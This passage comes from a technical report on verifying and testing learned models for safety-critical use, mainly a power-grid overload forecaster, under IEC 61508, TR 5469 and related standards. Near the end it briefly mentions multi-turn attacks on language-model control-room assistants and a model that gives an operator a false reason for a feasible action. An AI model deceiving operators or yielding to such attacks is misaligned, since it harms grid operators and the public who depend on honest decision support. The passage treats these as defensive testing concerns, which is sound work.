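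1. The data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis.
2. For each risk, the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
3. For each of these situations, the test data are large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system completely.
4. The results remain stable when inputs vary in ways that a person would regard as the same case.

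Robustness testing addresses the stability criterion. The demand for complete coverage is unrealistic for a neural network if taken literally, and the committee acknowledges elsewhere that tests of learned models are not always complete. The committee also warns that training may fail to produce the intended behaviour even when the data are well designed.

All four criteria depend on the hazard analysis. If the analysis overlooks storms during maintenance work, the data can meet every criterion without including any examples of them.

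### Data quality and the AI lifecycle

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. TR 5469, which appeared while the series was still in preparation, cites it for the importance of data quality but does not explain how to connect the series' contents to particular hazards. That connection is essential because five years of grid records could be accurate, complete and up to date, and still contain only two hours of strong north wind.

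ISO/IEC 5338 describes the lifecycle of an AI system as a set of processes, which an annex to TR 5469 maps to the phases of IEC 61508. Many of the pairs are unsurprising. Hazard and risk analysis corresponds to risk management, for example, and decommissioning to disposal. Two phases change more:

- Software design and development now includes acquiring knowledge and preparing data.
- System safety validation includes a process of continuous validation.

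The committee recommends starting from the functional safety lifecycle and adapting it to AI.

This mapping places data preparation after the specification of the software safety requirements, which is late if the data serve partly as the specification. A team could agree on a requirement for storms and discover only during data collection that hardly any storms are on record. Both lifecycles allow a team to repeat earlier phases if it accounts for the effects on other phases. Developers of learned models should plan for repeating phases from the start.

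### Harm without a fault

A learned model can cause harm even when all its hardware and software work as built. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards from insufficient performance, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. A typical example is a camera's failure to detect an obstacle in certain light.

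*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains why ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, was not enough for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. ISO 26262 covers deviations from a specification that it assumes is safe. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction. The standard also expects developers to resolve every error they find. This is impossible for a requirement such as detecting a pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of 1 metre, because intensive testing will always turn up exceptions.

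Werling and colleagues note that, outside the car industry, an inadequate sensor already counts as a functional safety problem. The forecast of 88 percent is likewise a systematic failure under IEC 61508. The standards differ more in what they ask developers to do about such problems. A systematic failure is corrected by removing its cause, whereas ISO 21448 lets developers leave a known weakness in place if the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. A grid company with a learned forecast has to decide whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable, since retraining will never eliminate every error. IEC 61508 offers little help with that decision because it generally does not quantify systematic failures.

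### ISO/PAS 8800 and AI safety requirements

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both car standards to AI. It leaves hazard analysis to those standards and starts from the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to the AI system. Developers refine these requirements by defining the input space more closely, limiting how often certain output errors may occur, and choosing metrics and thresholds. Data sets have their own lifecycle, which runs from safety analysis through requirements, design and validation to maintenance. ISO does not prescribe detailed product characteristics, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast, so each project has to make its own argument that its AI is safe.

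*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the derivation for a hands-off driving system for motorways. The hazard arises when a car is on a similar road beside the motorway, but the system locates it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The function receives no integrity level under ISO 26262, partly because the driver remains responsible. Yet the hazard could cause severe injuries and is not always easy to control, so ISO 21448 still calls for assessing the remaining risk. Skipping that assessment because the function has no integrity level would be a mistake, and a grid company could make a similar one by placing its aid at level C and then leaving it out of the hazard analysis.

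The derivation begins with a general requirement to confirm the car's location by diverse sensing and ends with nine specific ones. Three of them show where such requirements come from:

- From the desired property of reliability, the system must classify the location correctly at least 99 percent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- From the safety analysis, it must alert the driver and begin to slow the car within 100 milliseconds if its confidence falls below 0.80.
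- From known weaknesses, it must check the camera calibration and satellite positioning every ten minutes.

The example is a proof of concept, and its reliability figures are hard to reconcile. Another requirement is that the system compute its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the location five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. A performance requirement must therefore state its unit, such as errors per forecast or missed overloads per year.

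Abbaspour and colleagues also stress that ISO/PAS 8800 links each AI safety requirement to data set requirements in both directions. This restores some of the lost traceability. If a requirement mentions rain, a reviewer can find the rainy images that support it. The reviewer can also pick any other group of images and ask what purpose it serves.

However, Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They find ISO 21448 vague on how to make this conversion for highly automated cars.

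### A case study on battery charge

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and, in extreme cases, enter thermal runaway, in which the heat causes further heating.

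The design in the case study adds a conventional monitor, which uses voltage and temperature to block the network's output before thermal runaway can occur. ISO 26262 applies to the monitor and to the vehicle function as a whole, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the network. Engineers can then place the strictest requirements on the monitor, which is simpler than the network. Some safety requirements still apply to the network unless the monitor can intervene in every one of its failure modes. In the case study several still apply, including the detection of estimates that remain stuck at a plausible value.

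The researchers also tested how a published, already trained network reacts to faulty inputs. They fixed one bit at a time at 0 or 1 in the 64-bit number that stores each input. Voltage faults changed the estimated charge most, followed by current and then temperature. But fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs, so the size of a disturbance was a poor guide to its effect, probably because the network gives its inputs different weights. The effect also depended on the state of the battery. Fixing one of the voltage bits at 1 mattered only below about 44 percent charge.

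These results measure sensitivity to faults, which is only part of safety. Skoglund and colleagues compared the disturbed estimates with undisturbed ones rather than with the true charge, and set no limit for an acceptable error. The training data came from six discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while a battery charges. The researchers left evaluating the monitor to future work, although the protection against thermal runaway depends on it.

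Infrastructure operators can copy the division between a conventional part and a learned part. A grid company could assess its relays under IEC 61508 and use the AI methods only for the forecasting model. The monitor is harder to copy. A battery monitor can detect danger as it develops by measuring voltage and temperature, but nobody can measure an overload that is still an hour away, so a monitor for the grid company's decision aid would need its own forecast.

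Two other differences make the problem harder for the grid than for cars. Integrity levels for cars depend partly on how well the driver can control a dangerous situation. A driver can usually see the road directly, while a grid operator may have only the forecast to show what the next hour will bring. Car makers can collect data from thousands of similar vehicles, whereas a model for one network may have only that network's history to learn from.

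### Worked example: a missed overload in a storm

Suppose the grid company analyses this hazard. During a storm, power from the wind farm overloads a line. The aid gives no warning, so the operator does nothing, and the relay disconnects the line. The power moves to neighbouring lines, their relays disconnect them too, and the region loses its supply even though every relay has worked correctly. All figures in this example are illustrative.

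**Performance requirement.** Storms cause four overloads a year, and one in 50 of the resulting disconnections starts a blackout. Without the aid, there would be a blackout about once every 12.5 years. The company can tolerate one every 50 years, or one disconnection a year, so the aid and the operator must together prevent three out of four storm overloads. If operators respond correctly and in time to 90 percent of warnings, the model must warn of at least five out of six overloads (0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 0.83).

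The 90 percent is an assumption that the company has to confirm in trials with operators. It also needs conditions, such as counting a warning only if it appears at least 30 minutes before the overload. The company might also allow no more than one false warning for every two correct ones, because operators who see many false warnings may stop responding.

Preventing three out of four overloads reduces the risk by a factor of four, but SIL 1 starts at a factor of ten. IEC 61508 does not cover a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own and needs less than SIL 1. A supplier could therefore argue that the standard does not apply to the aid for this hazard, whether or not a blackout counts as harm. The company can still use the standard's methods and write the requirement into the contract.

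**Data attributes.** The engineers list the conditions that could cause or hide the overload:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Wind direction | North; other |
| Wind farm output | Low; high; falling as turbines shut down |
| Electricity demand | Low; medium; high |
| Air temperature, which affects line capacity | Cold; mild; hot |
| Neighbouring line | In service; out of service |
| Measurements | On time; late |

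There are 216 combinations of these values. Since checking all combinations is often unrealistic, TR 5469 describes a method from software testing in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. Nine well-chosen situations can cover all 93 pairs in the table. But nine situations cannot include all 12 combinations of wind direction, wind farm output and the state of the neighbouring line, and one of these may be the most dangerous. The committee lets the strictness of coverage depend on the severity of each risk, so the company could require all 12.

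The test set can draw on about 20 storm overloads from five years of records, and the wind farm has been running for only eight months. The company can add simulated storms after checking the simulator against measured power flows. It can also use the simulator to estimate what a line would have carried in past storms if operators had not intervened. For cases with too little data, TR 5469 lists loosening the coverage standard as an option, along with recording what engineers will check individually in system tests. Here, that would mean loosening the standard for the rarest storms, which may be the ones that cause a blackout.

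The company should also put each storm entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. A ten-hour storm produces 120 very similar forecasts. A model trained on half of them would probably do well on the other half, even if it failed in the next storm.

Finally, the company has to look at the results for each combination separately. Suppose the test set contains 24 storm overloads, and a neighbouring line was out of service during four of them. A model warns of 19 of the other 20 overloads, but only one of these four. It has caught 20 out of 24, or five out of six, which meets the requirement, yet it misses three out of four overloads in the situation where a blackout is most likely. The company needs a separate requirement for that situation, and far more than four examples to show that a model meets it.

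## Verifying a learned model: tests, coverage and formal proof

Verification has to show that the grid company's forecasting model meets its requirements, such as warning of at least five out of six storm overloads. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the functional safety standard, lists techniques for this purpose, but they were intended for programs that people write line by line. Annex A of TR 5469 comments on how each technique applies to AI.

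### Which IEC 61508-3 techniques carry over

The annex separates elements that are the same in every application, such as the program libraries that do a network's arithmetic, from elements that depend on the application, above all the trained model. Its comments sort the techniques roughly as follows:

| Reach of the technique | Examples |
|---|---|
| Carries over to the model | Black-box testing, boundary values, probabilistic testing, process simulation, fault tree analysis, repeating tests after a change |
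| Covers mainly the surrounding code | Coding standards, restricted programming languages, control flow and data flow analysis, structural test coverage |
| Works only in part or not at all | Formal proof of the whole application, tracing a safety requirement to the model, stateless design |

Techniques in the top row work from inputs, outputs and hazards, so they depend little on how the system works internally. Even so, a technique marked "applicable" can be less useful for a neural network than the label suggests. For example, testers often divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and try a few values from each. In a relay, 1,300 and 1,400 amperes take the same path through the code, so testing one value gives good evidence of how the relay will handle the other. With a neural network, testing one storm doesn't give the same assurance about a similar one.

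Some techniques need a new definition. For example, IEC 61508-3 limits the size of software modules, and the annex suggests counting a network's nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. Other comments are hard to follow. The annex calls stateless design, in which a program keeps nothing from one calculation to the next, "not appropriate" for AI without giving a reason. However, a forecasting model with fixed parameters can easily work this way.

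The annex also applies only to class I elements, which existing standards can handle. A supplier who cites it for a class II neural network has shown which techniques might help, but still has to justify the additional methods that class II requires.

### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. IEC 61508-3 lists targets of 100 percent for entry points, statements, branches, and the individual conditions within decisions. Branch coverage is informative for the relay because its requirement distinguishes currents above 1,200 amperes from the rest, and the code has a branch for each case. Full branch coverage therefore requires a test of both. TR 5469 explains that the structure of conventional software corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, and that most models learned from data lack this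 correspondence.

The program that runs a neural network repeats a few operations. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and, in many networks, replaces negative sums with zero. A unit that does this is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. One forecast for a calm afternoon runs practically every line of this code, and probably both branches of the comparison with zero, since some sums will be positive and others negative. The company could therefore report 100 percent code coverage without testing the network on any storms.

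Testers could measure a neural network's coverage by counting the patterns of active units that the tests trigger, instead of the lines of code they run. But a network with three layers of 250 ReLUs has up to 2⁷⁵⁰ patterns. Many of these can never occur, but tests will reach only a tiny share of the rest. The patterns also don't correspond to specific hazards, so a high count would not show whether the tests included a given hazard, such as a north wind.

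### Test levels in ISO/IEC TS 42119-2

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), a specification for testing AI systems, puts structural techniques at the level of unit testing, where they address code below the level of the model. It adds two levels to the usual sequence, data quality testing and model testing. For the grid aid, the sequence might look like this:

1. **Unit testing:** does the code convert megawatts to percentages correctly?
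2. **Data quality testing:** do the records contain enough storms, with correct times and line names?
3. **Model testing:** does the model warn of overloads in storms that the developers kept out of training?
4. **Integration testing:** does each measurement reach the right input of the model?
5. **System testing:** does the complete aid put the right actions on the screen in time?
6. **Acceptance testing:** is the aid acceptable to the people who will use it?

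ISO/IEC published the document in November 2025. Testers have to follow the processes and documentation rules of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a general series on software testing, and choose their methods according to risk. They rank each risk by its consequences and its likelihood, which can depend on factors such as staff skills and the quality of the requirements. The ranking helps them decide where to test most, but it does not set a pass mark. The five-out-of-six figure came from the hazard analysis, and a company could follow the test processes faithfully with a much weaker figure.

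### Testing without a known right answer

A tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct. A load forecast can be checked against the measurement an hour later, provided that nobody has changed the flows in the meantime. The ranked list of actions cannot be checked this way, because no measurement shows which action would have been best. Combinatorial testing, which reduced 216 combinations of storm conditions to nine situations in the earlier example, does not solve this problem because it selects inputs without determining the correct outputs.

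Metamorphic testing does not need a complete oracle. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect and compares the two outputs. If two identical lines run side by side between the same substations, for instance, swapping their measurements should swap their forecasts. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025), a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, notes that such comparisons work without labelled data. However, they can be too easy to pass. A model that always forecasts 60 percent for every line would pass the swapping test.

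The expected effect also has to be right. Extra demand next to a wind farm, for example, can reduce the load on a line by using power that would otherwise have travelled along it, so more demand does not always mean more load.

In back-to-back testing, testers give the same inputs to two versions of a system and investigate any differences in the outputs. The grid company could compare the model with a conventional power-flow calculation that uses forecast weather and demand. TR 5469 warns that versions trained on the same data are likely to leave the same situations uncovered. Suppose two models each miss one storm overload in 10. If their errors were independent, they would both miss one overload in 100. If neither was trained on examples of north winds, they may both miss the same one in 10, and the comparison will show no difference in those cases.

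### Validating the simulator

A simulator can produce both the inputs and the expected answers for a test, including for situations too dangerous to create in a real plant and combinations of faults that testers could not try on real equipment. TR 5469 lists accurate "ground truth", meaning known correct answers, among the advantages. But those answers are correct only for the simulated grid. If the simulator shuts down wind turbines one after another in a gale while the real control system stops them all at once, a model could pass every simulated test and still fail in a real gale.

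Developers should therefore verify and validate the simulator before they use it to approve an AI system. The technical report names four attributes to assess:

- **Fitness for purpose:** the simulator suits the test objective and represents the relevant conditions, such as storms during maintenance work.
- **Capability:** its tests can reveal the faults that matter.
- **Correctness:** its software solves the intended equations without errors.
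- **Accuracy:** its results agree with measurements from the real system.

Accuracy is the hardest property to show for a power grid simulator. Physical tests can expose effects that are difficult to simulate, such as hardware delays and cascades. But a company will not cause a regional blackout to check its simulator, so it has to use recorded disturbances. Records that engineers used to tune the simulator cannot serve as independent evidence of its accuracy. Similarly, if a supplier trains a model on simulated storms and tests it in the same simulator, a good result shows mainly that the model has learned to imitate the simulator.

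The pass mark should allow for the simulator's remaining inaccuracy. If simulated loadings differ from measured ones by up to 4 percentage points, a simulated loading of 97 percent could be a real overload of 101 percent. The company should therefore treat any simulated loading above 96 percent as a possible overload.

ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 (2025) uses "verification and validation analysis" to cover simulation, formal methods and evaluation (such as benchmarking and statistical analysis), all of which complement testing. It abbreviates "system in the loop" as SIL, while TR 5469 uses SIL for "software in the loop". Buyers should check what a supplier means by successful "SIL testing", because it may not refer to a safety integrity level.

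The document is still a draft. The final vote ended in September 2025, and the text went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft on 6 February 2026, and a catalogue entry from August still listed it as a draft.

### Statistical, formal and empirical robustness methods

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep up its performance when conditions vary. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. It begins with an overview of existing methods, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), which distinguishes three kinds:

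- Statistical methods measure performance on many samples of varied or disturbed inputs.
- Formal methods prove a property for every input in a defined range. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a full International Standard, covers them.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, for example in a field trial.

The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, on which voting closed on 28 April 2026, covers the statistical methods. One of them compares a system's performance in expected and unexpected conditions. The system counts as robust if the drop in performance stays below a threshold that the organisation set in advance. Suppose one forecasting model warns of 94 percent of overloads in ordinary weather and 86 percent in storms, while another warns of 75 and 72 percent. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, only the second model counts as robust, although the first warns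 of more overloads even in storms. The organisation therefore also needs to set a minimum level of performance.

The draft also allows developers who set no threshold at the start to set one during design, after measuring baseline performance. A threshold set this way may reflect what the model can already do instead of what the hazard analysis requires.

Other statistical methods estimate how likely a model is to violate a stated property, and can focus sampling on rare events. They can search widely and find counterexamples, but they cannot guarantee that none remain. The draft also treats consistently confident outputs as a sign of robustness, although TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving confident but wrong outputs.

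### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to make the model fail. Random testing is bad at finding such changes. For example, the grid model might receive 400 measurements, where an error within each sensor's normal accuracy can move the forecast up or down by 0.02 points. If the effects add and their directions are random, most cancel out and the forecast typically moves by about 0.4 points. An attacker who chooses every direction can move the forecast by 8 points, enough to lower it from 104 percent to 96.

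Testers can search for these changes by working out which inputs the model is most sensitive to. A search that finds no weakness doesn't prove there is none, because a better search might find one. TR 5469 grades the countermeasures by how demanding the requirements are. Less demanding uses might need only regularization, which discourages extreme weights. For the middle range it adds adversarial training, which puts inputs changed in this way into the training data. For the most demanding uses it lists formally checked training and the maximum safe radius, the largest change that cannot make the model fail.

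### A bound-propagation example

A formal method begins with an exact statement of the property. For a local robustness property, let *x* be a list of inputs, *f* the model, *ε* the permitted change in each input and *δ* the permitted change in the output. The property is:

For every *x′* with |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for all *i*: |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *δ*

In words, no permitted change to the inputs can move the output by more than *δ*. The following network is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are the output *w* of a wind farm in hundreds of megawatts and the demand *d* in gigawatts. Two ReLUs, *h₁* and *h₂*, lead to a forecast of line loading in percent:

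- *h₁* = max(0, *w* + *d*)
- *h₂* = max(0, *w* − *d*)
- *f* = 50 + 30*h₁* − 20*h₂*

At *w* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the forecast is 50 + 45 − 10 = 85 percent. The company wants to prove that it moves by no more than 7 points if each input is off by up to 0.1. The simplest method carries ranges through the network:

1. *w* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *d* between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. *h₁* therefore lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and *h₂* between 0.3 and 0.7.
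3. The forecast is at least 50 + 39 − 14 = 75 and at most 50 + 51 − 6 = 95.

These bounds allow a change of 10 points, so the proof fails. But the property may still be true, because the bounds combine cases that cannot occur together. The figure of 95 combines the highest *h₁*, which requires *w* = 1.1, with the lowest *h₂*, which requires *w* = 0.9.

A better method keeps track of the inputs. Both sums are always positive in this range, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the formula simplifies to *f* = 50 + 10*w* + 50*d*. The forecast lies between 79 and 91 and can move by at most 6 points, which proves the property. If the company had asked for a maximum change of 5 points, *w* = 1.1 and *d* = 0.6 would have been a counterexample.

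Larger networks are harder to verify because many of the sums passed to their ReLUs can be either positive or negative. If a sum lies between −1 and 3, a verification program can enclose the ReLU between straight lines, but when the sum is zero, the upper line is at 0.75 and the true output is 0. Such gaps add up from layer to layer. The program can close a gap by treating negative and positive sums as separate cases, but *n* undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases.

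DTS 42119-3 describes this trade-off by calling a method sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Carrying ranges through the network is sound but incomplete, as the failed proof shows. The draft adds that verifying deep neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network.

### Formal verification of networks for power grids

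Grid operators use a calculation called AC optimal power flow to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and stay within limits on voltages, currents and generators. A neural network can approximate the answer much faster. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained such networks for four test grids with 57 to 793 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect). Each network has three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units.

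They compared two designs. A "power" network predicts generator settings, and a conventional program then calculates the rest of the grid's state. A "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and all the other quantities are calculated from those voltages by formula. In tests on 5,000 demand scenarios, both designs came within about 4 percent of the cheapest solution, and most of their limit violations were small. The voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the conventional solver, and the power networks were 40 to 140 times as fast. These speeds are for the predictions only; the proofs ran separately on a university computing cluster.

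The researchers tried to prove a ceiling on how far any prediction could break a limit, for all demands in the input range. A verification program tested candidate ceilings in turn, lowering the ceiling after each proof and raising it after each counterexample. If a query timed out, the researchers kept the last ceiling that the program had proved. A high ceiling can therefore mean either that the network is unsafe for some input or that the program needed more time.

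Giraud and colleagues also added a penalty for the worst possible violation to the training. This reduced the proven ceiling on generator power violations by at least 55 percent for the power networks. The ceiling on generator voltage violations fell to at most 0.1 per unit, or 10 percent of the nominal voltage, for all four grids, and to zero for the 118-bus grid.

The researchers describe their work as the first complete verification of all operational limits for networks of this kind on large grids. They proved an upper bound on how far the networks can violate each limit, which does not guarantee that the networks always stay within the limits. A guarantee that voltage will be no more than 10 percent of nominal outside its permitted band would not satisfy a control engineer, but testing cannot provide even that. The proven bounds were higher than the worst violations in the test set.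 Some of that difference may be real violations that 5,000 scenarios missed, and some may come from loose bounds.

The two designs also show that what is easy to prove may not be what engineers most want. The power network's predictions lead to an exact balance of supply and demand, but the proof method cannot follow the conventional program's repeated calculations, so the proofs cover only the generator limits. Proofs for the voltage network cover all the limits, but its predictions may not quite match demand, and the researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1 percent across the system.

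### What a proof leaves open

A proof holds only for its stated range of inputs. In this study, demand varied between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value and the layout of each grid stayed fixed. The results therefore do not cover record demand or a line out of service, when the grid company most fears a blackout.

The range of inputs a proof covers can also shrink during verification. If a verification program can neither prove nor disprove a property, DTS 42119-3 suggests strengthening the condition on the inputs or outputs. Strengthening the input condition may mean, for example, limiting the proof to wind speeds below 20 metres per second. The proof could then succeed but exclude the storms it was meant to cover. An assessor should compare the final range with the operating domain in the hazard analysis.

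The deployed model may also differ from the one that was formally verified. Engineers often reduce a network's numerical precision so that it runs on smaller hardware. DIS 24029-3 recommends using statistical methods to assess how such a change affects robustness.

The most important question is whether the proof covers the right property. Suppose the company proves that measurement errors can move its forecast of 88 percent by no more than 2 points, but the line will actually reach 106 percent. The proof is correct, but it establishes only that a dangerously low forecast is stable.

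Optimal power flow suits formal proof because the limits and the laws of physics form a specification. There is no similar specification for the load on a line an hour from now, which also depends on future weather and on what people do. The company could require the model to forecast a load of at least 95 percent whenever a conventional calculation with the same inputs gives more than 100 percent. This property is useful, but the safety of the result then depends on that calculation and the weather forecast behind it.

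### Testing language-model assistants

Language models are harder to test because their inputs and outputs can be free text. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) evaluates an assistant that receives requests to connect new equipment to a grid and chooses which of 11 software tools to run, including power-flow calculations and checks of what happens when a component fails. This is planning work, which allows more time than a control room does, but an assistant for operators would also have to turn a request into the right calculation.

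The evaluation used 50 scenarios on a standard test grid with 118 buses. The assistant, running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, parsed every request correctly but chose the right tools in only 42 scenarios (84 percent). With so few scenarios, the true success rate in choosing tools could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 92 percent, even if the scenarios are typical of real requests. Newer language models may do better.

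In another suite, which tested a mechanism that adds lessons from failures to later prompts, the assistant passed 49 of 56 scenarios. An assessor would want to know whether the lessons came from the same scenarios. If so, the assistant would have already seen some of the answers. Each new lesson also changes the system under test, as stored corrections would.

A pass rate also does not show how serious the failures are. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and compared them with practice in safety engineering. They found that 166 relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions and only 36 distinguished degrees of harm. If a control-room assistant were scored by pass rate, giving the wrong time for a routine alarm and leaving out a failed relay would each count as one error. Testers should report the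 two separately and estimate how often each situation arises in service.

How testers score the assistant's answer also affects whether they can reproduce the result. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring. If the assistant only has to assign an alarm to one of 20 categories, testers can compare the probabilities the model gives each category and will get the same result every time. If it writes a summary, the result depends on settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, so testers have to record these settings and repeat the test.

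The framework explicitly excludes real-time control, and its limits would be far too loose for a control room. For example, the rule that automatically gives an assistant the lowest safety rating applies only if at least 20 percent of its actions are unsafe.

Most of the methods for numerical models survive the change to free text only in part:

| Method | Use for a free-text assistant |
|---|---|
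| Structural code coverage | Tests the surrounding program only |
| Combinatorial testing | Works for conditions that testers can list, such as the type and number of alarms, but not for every wording |
| Metamorphic testing | Works if testers know which changes preserve the meaning |
| Back-to-back testing | Needs a way to decide whether two different texts say the same thing |
| Simulation | Works for proposed actions, less well for summaries |
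| Formal proof | Works for a separate program that checks the output, hardly for the text itself |

Metamorphic tests for text need particular care when the text contains equipment names. DIS 24029-3 gives the example of swapping neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors and checking that the output stays the same. In a control room, this swap can turn "line 14" into "line 41", and an assistant that gives the same answer to both requests would pass the test when it should fail. Testers should leave equipment names unchanged in these tests and write separate tests in which a different name must lead to a different answer.

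Attackers can also spread their attempts over a conversation, which a test made up of isolated questions would miss. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), on decision support for transmission control rooms, cites a benchmark for such attacks on language models acting as operators in safety-critical control rooms.

Developers can use more of the established methods again if they restrict the model's output. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model that proposes actions in a fixed grammar, so that existing grid software can read them and check whether they are feasible. Testers then have an oracle for each proposed action and can simulate thousands of proposals without anyone reading them. These checks do not cover any explanations the model gives in ordinary language. A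 feasible switching operation would pass every check even if the model gave the operator a false reason for it.

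## How much testing a safety integrity level demands

Probability theory gives the number of tests a system must pass to support a claim that it meets the failure target of its safety integrity level (SIL). Computing time rarely limits this testing. A forecasting model that takes a tenth of a second per run can process 30,000 test cases in less than an hour, but finding 30,000 realistic dangerous situations with known correct answers is much harder.

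### The failure-rate bands

IEC 61508 has two sets of targets:

| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A low-demand function, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, is needed no more than once a year. The hourly targets apply to functions needed more often and to those that run continuously, such as software that keeps a train below its permitted speed.

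The same equipment can fall into different bands depending on how often it has to act. The relay from the earlier example, which fails once in 1,000 overloads, is in the SIL 2 band if it faces one overload a year. With 12 overloads a year, the hourly targets apply. The relay then fails once in 83 years, or 1.4 times in a million hours, which puts it in the lower SIL 1 band.

### Deriving the number of tests

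Suppose that a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier demands. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p* need enough tests to make a lucky run unlikely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

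For *p* = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, so the system has to pass 299 tests. A system that fails once in 100 demands would pass all 299 slightly less than 5 percent of the time.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free demands at 95% confidence | Failure-free demands at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
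| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small *p*, the number of failure-free demands needed is close to 3/*p* at 95 percent confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99 percent. IEC uses these approximations in Annex D of part 7 of the standard, whose first edition lists 300 demands for SIL 1 at 95 percent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), a critique of that annex, gives 30 for the same level. The figures differ tenfold because IEC uses the strict end of each band and Ladkin and Littlewood use the lenient end. Testing against the target from the risk assessment is safer. The 80-fold risk reduction in the earlier SIL 1 example requires a failure probability of at most 0.0125, which takes 239 failure-free demands to demonstrate at 95 percent confidence.

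Suppose the grid company wants to let the model disconnect lines automatically, and the model detects all 24 storm overloads in the test set. At 95 percent confidence, this would show only that the failure probability is below 11.7 percent, while even the lenient end of SIL 1 requires it to be below 10 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent, the strict end of SIL 1, would take 299 storm overloads without a miss. At four a year, the company would need 75 years to collect them.

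### Hours of operation

For a continuous function with a constant failure rate *λ*, the probability of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*), so showing with confidence *C* that the rate is below *λ* takes *t* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *λ* failure-free hours. At 95 percent confidence, the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour takes 2.9957 / 10⁻⁵, or about 300,000 hours, which is 34 years of operation. The SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour takes 34,000 years.

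A manufacturer with 100 identical units in service could collect 300,000 hours in 125 days, but a company whose model forecasts the load on a single network has only one unit.

### What one failure does to the claim

If a system fails once in 299 demands, the testers can no longer rule out a failure probability of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. They can rule out only probabilities of 1.6 percent or higher. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 demands to rule out 1 percent.

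The testers have to choose the plan in advance. Suppose they plan 299 tests, see one failure, then run another 174 and accept the system because only one of the 473 tests failed. A system that fails once in 100 demands would pass this two-step procedure 7.6 percent of the time, so the true confidence is about 92 percent.

Developers will usually want to correct the fault instead. For a learned model, this normally means retraining, which can change the model's behaviour everywhere, so the count starts again at zero.

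Systems that meet the target often fail these tests too. A system with a failure probability of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent target, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 demands without a failure. To have a 75 percent chance, it would need a failure probability of about a tenth of the target.

A decision aid that needs less than SIL 1 requires less testing, but its performance is still hard to demonstrate. The grid company requires its model to warn of at least five out of six storm overloads. Warning of 17 overloads with no misses would show this at 95 percent confidence. The earlier model warned of 20 out of 24 overloads, which shows only that it warns of at least 66 percent, at the same confidence level.

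### Assumptions behind the formula

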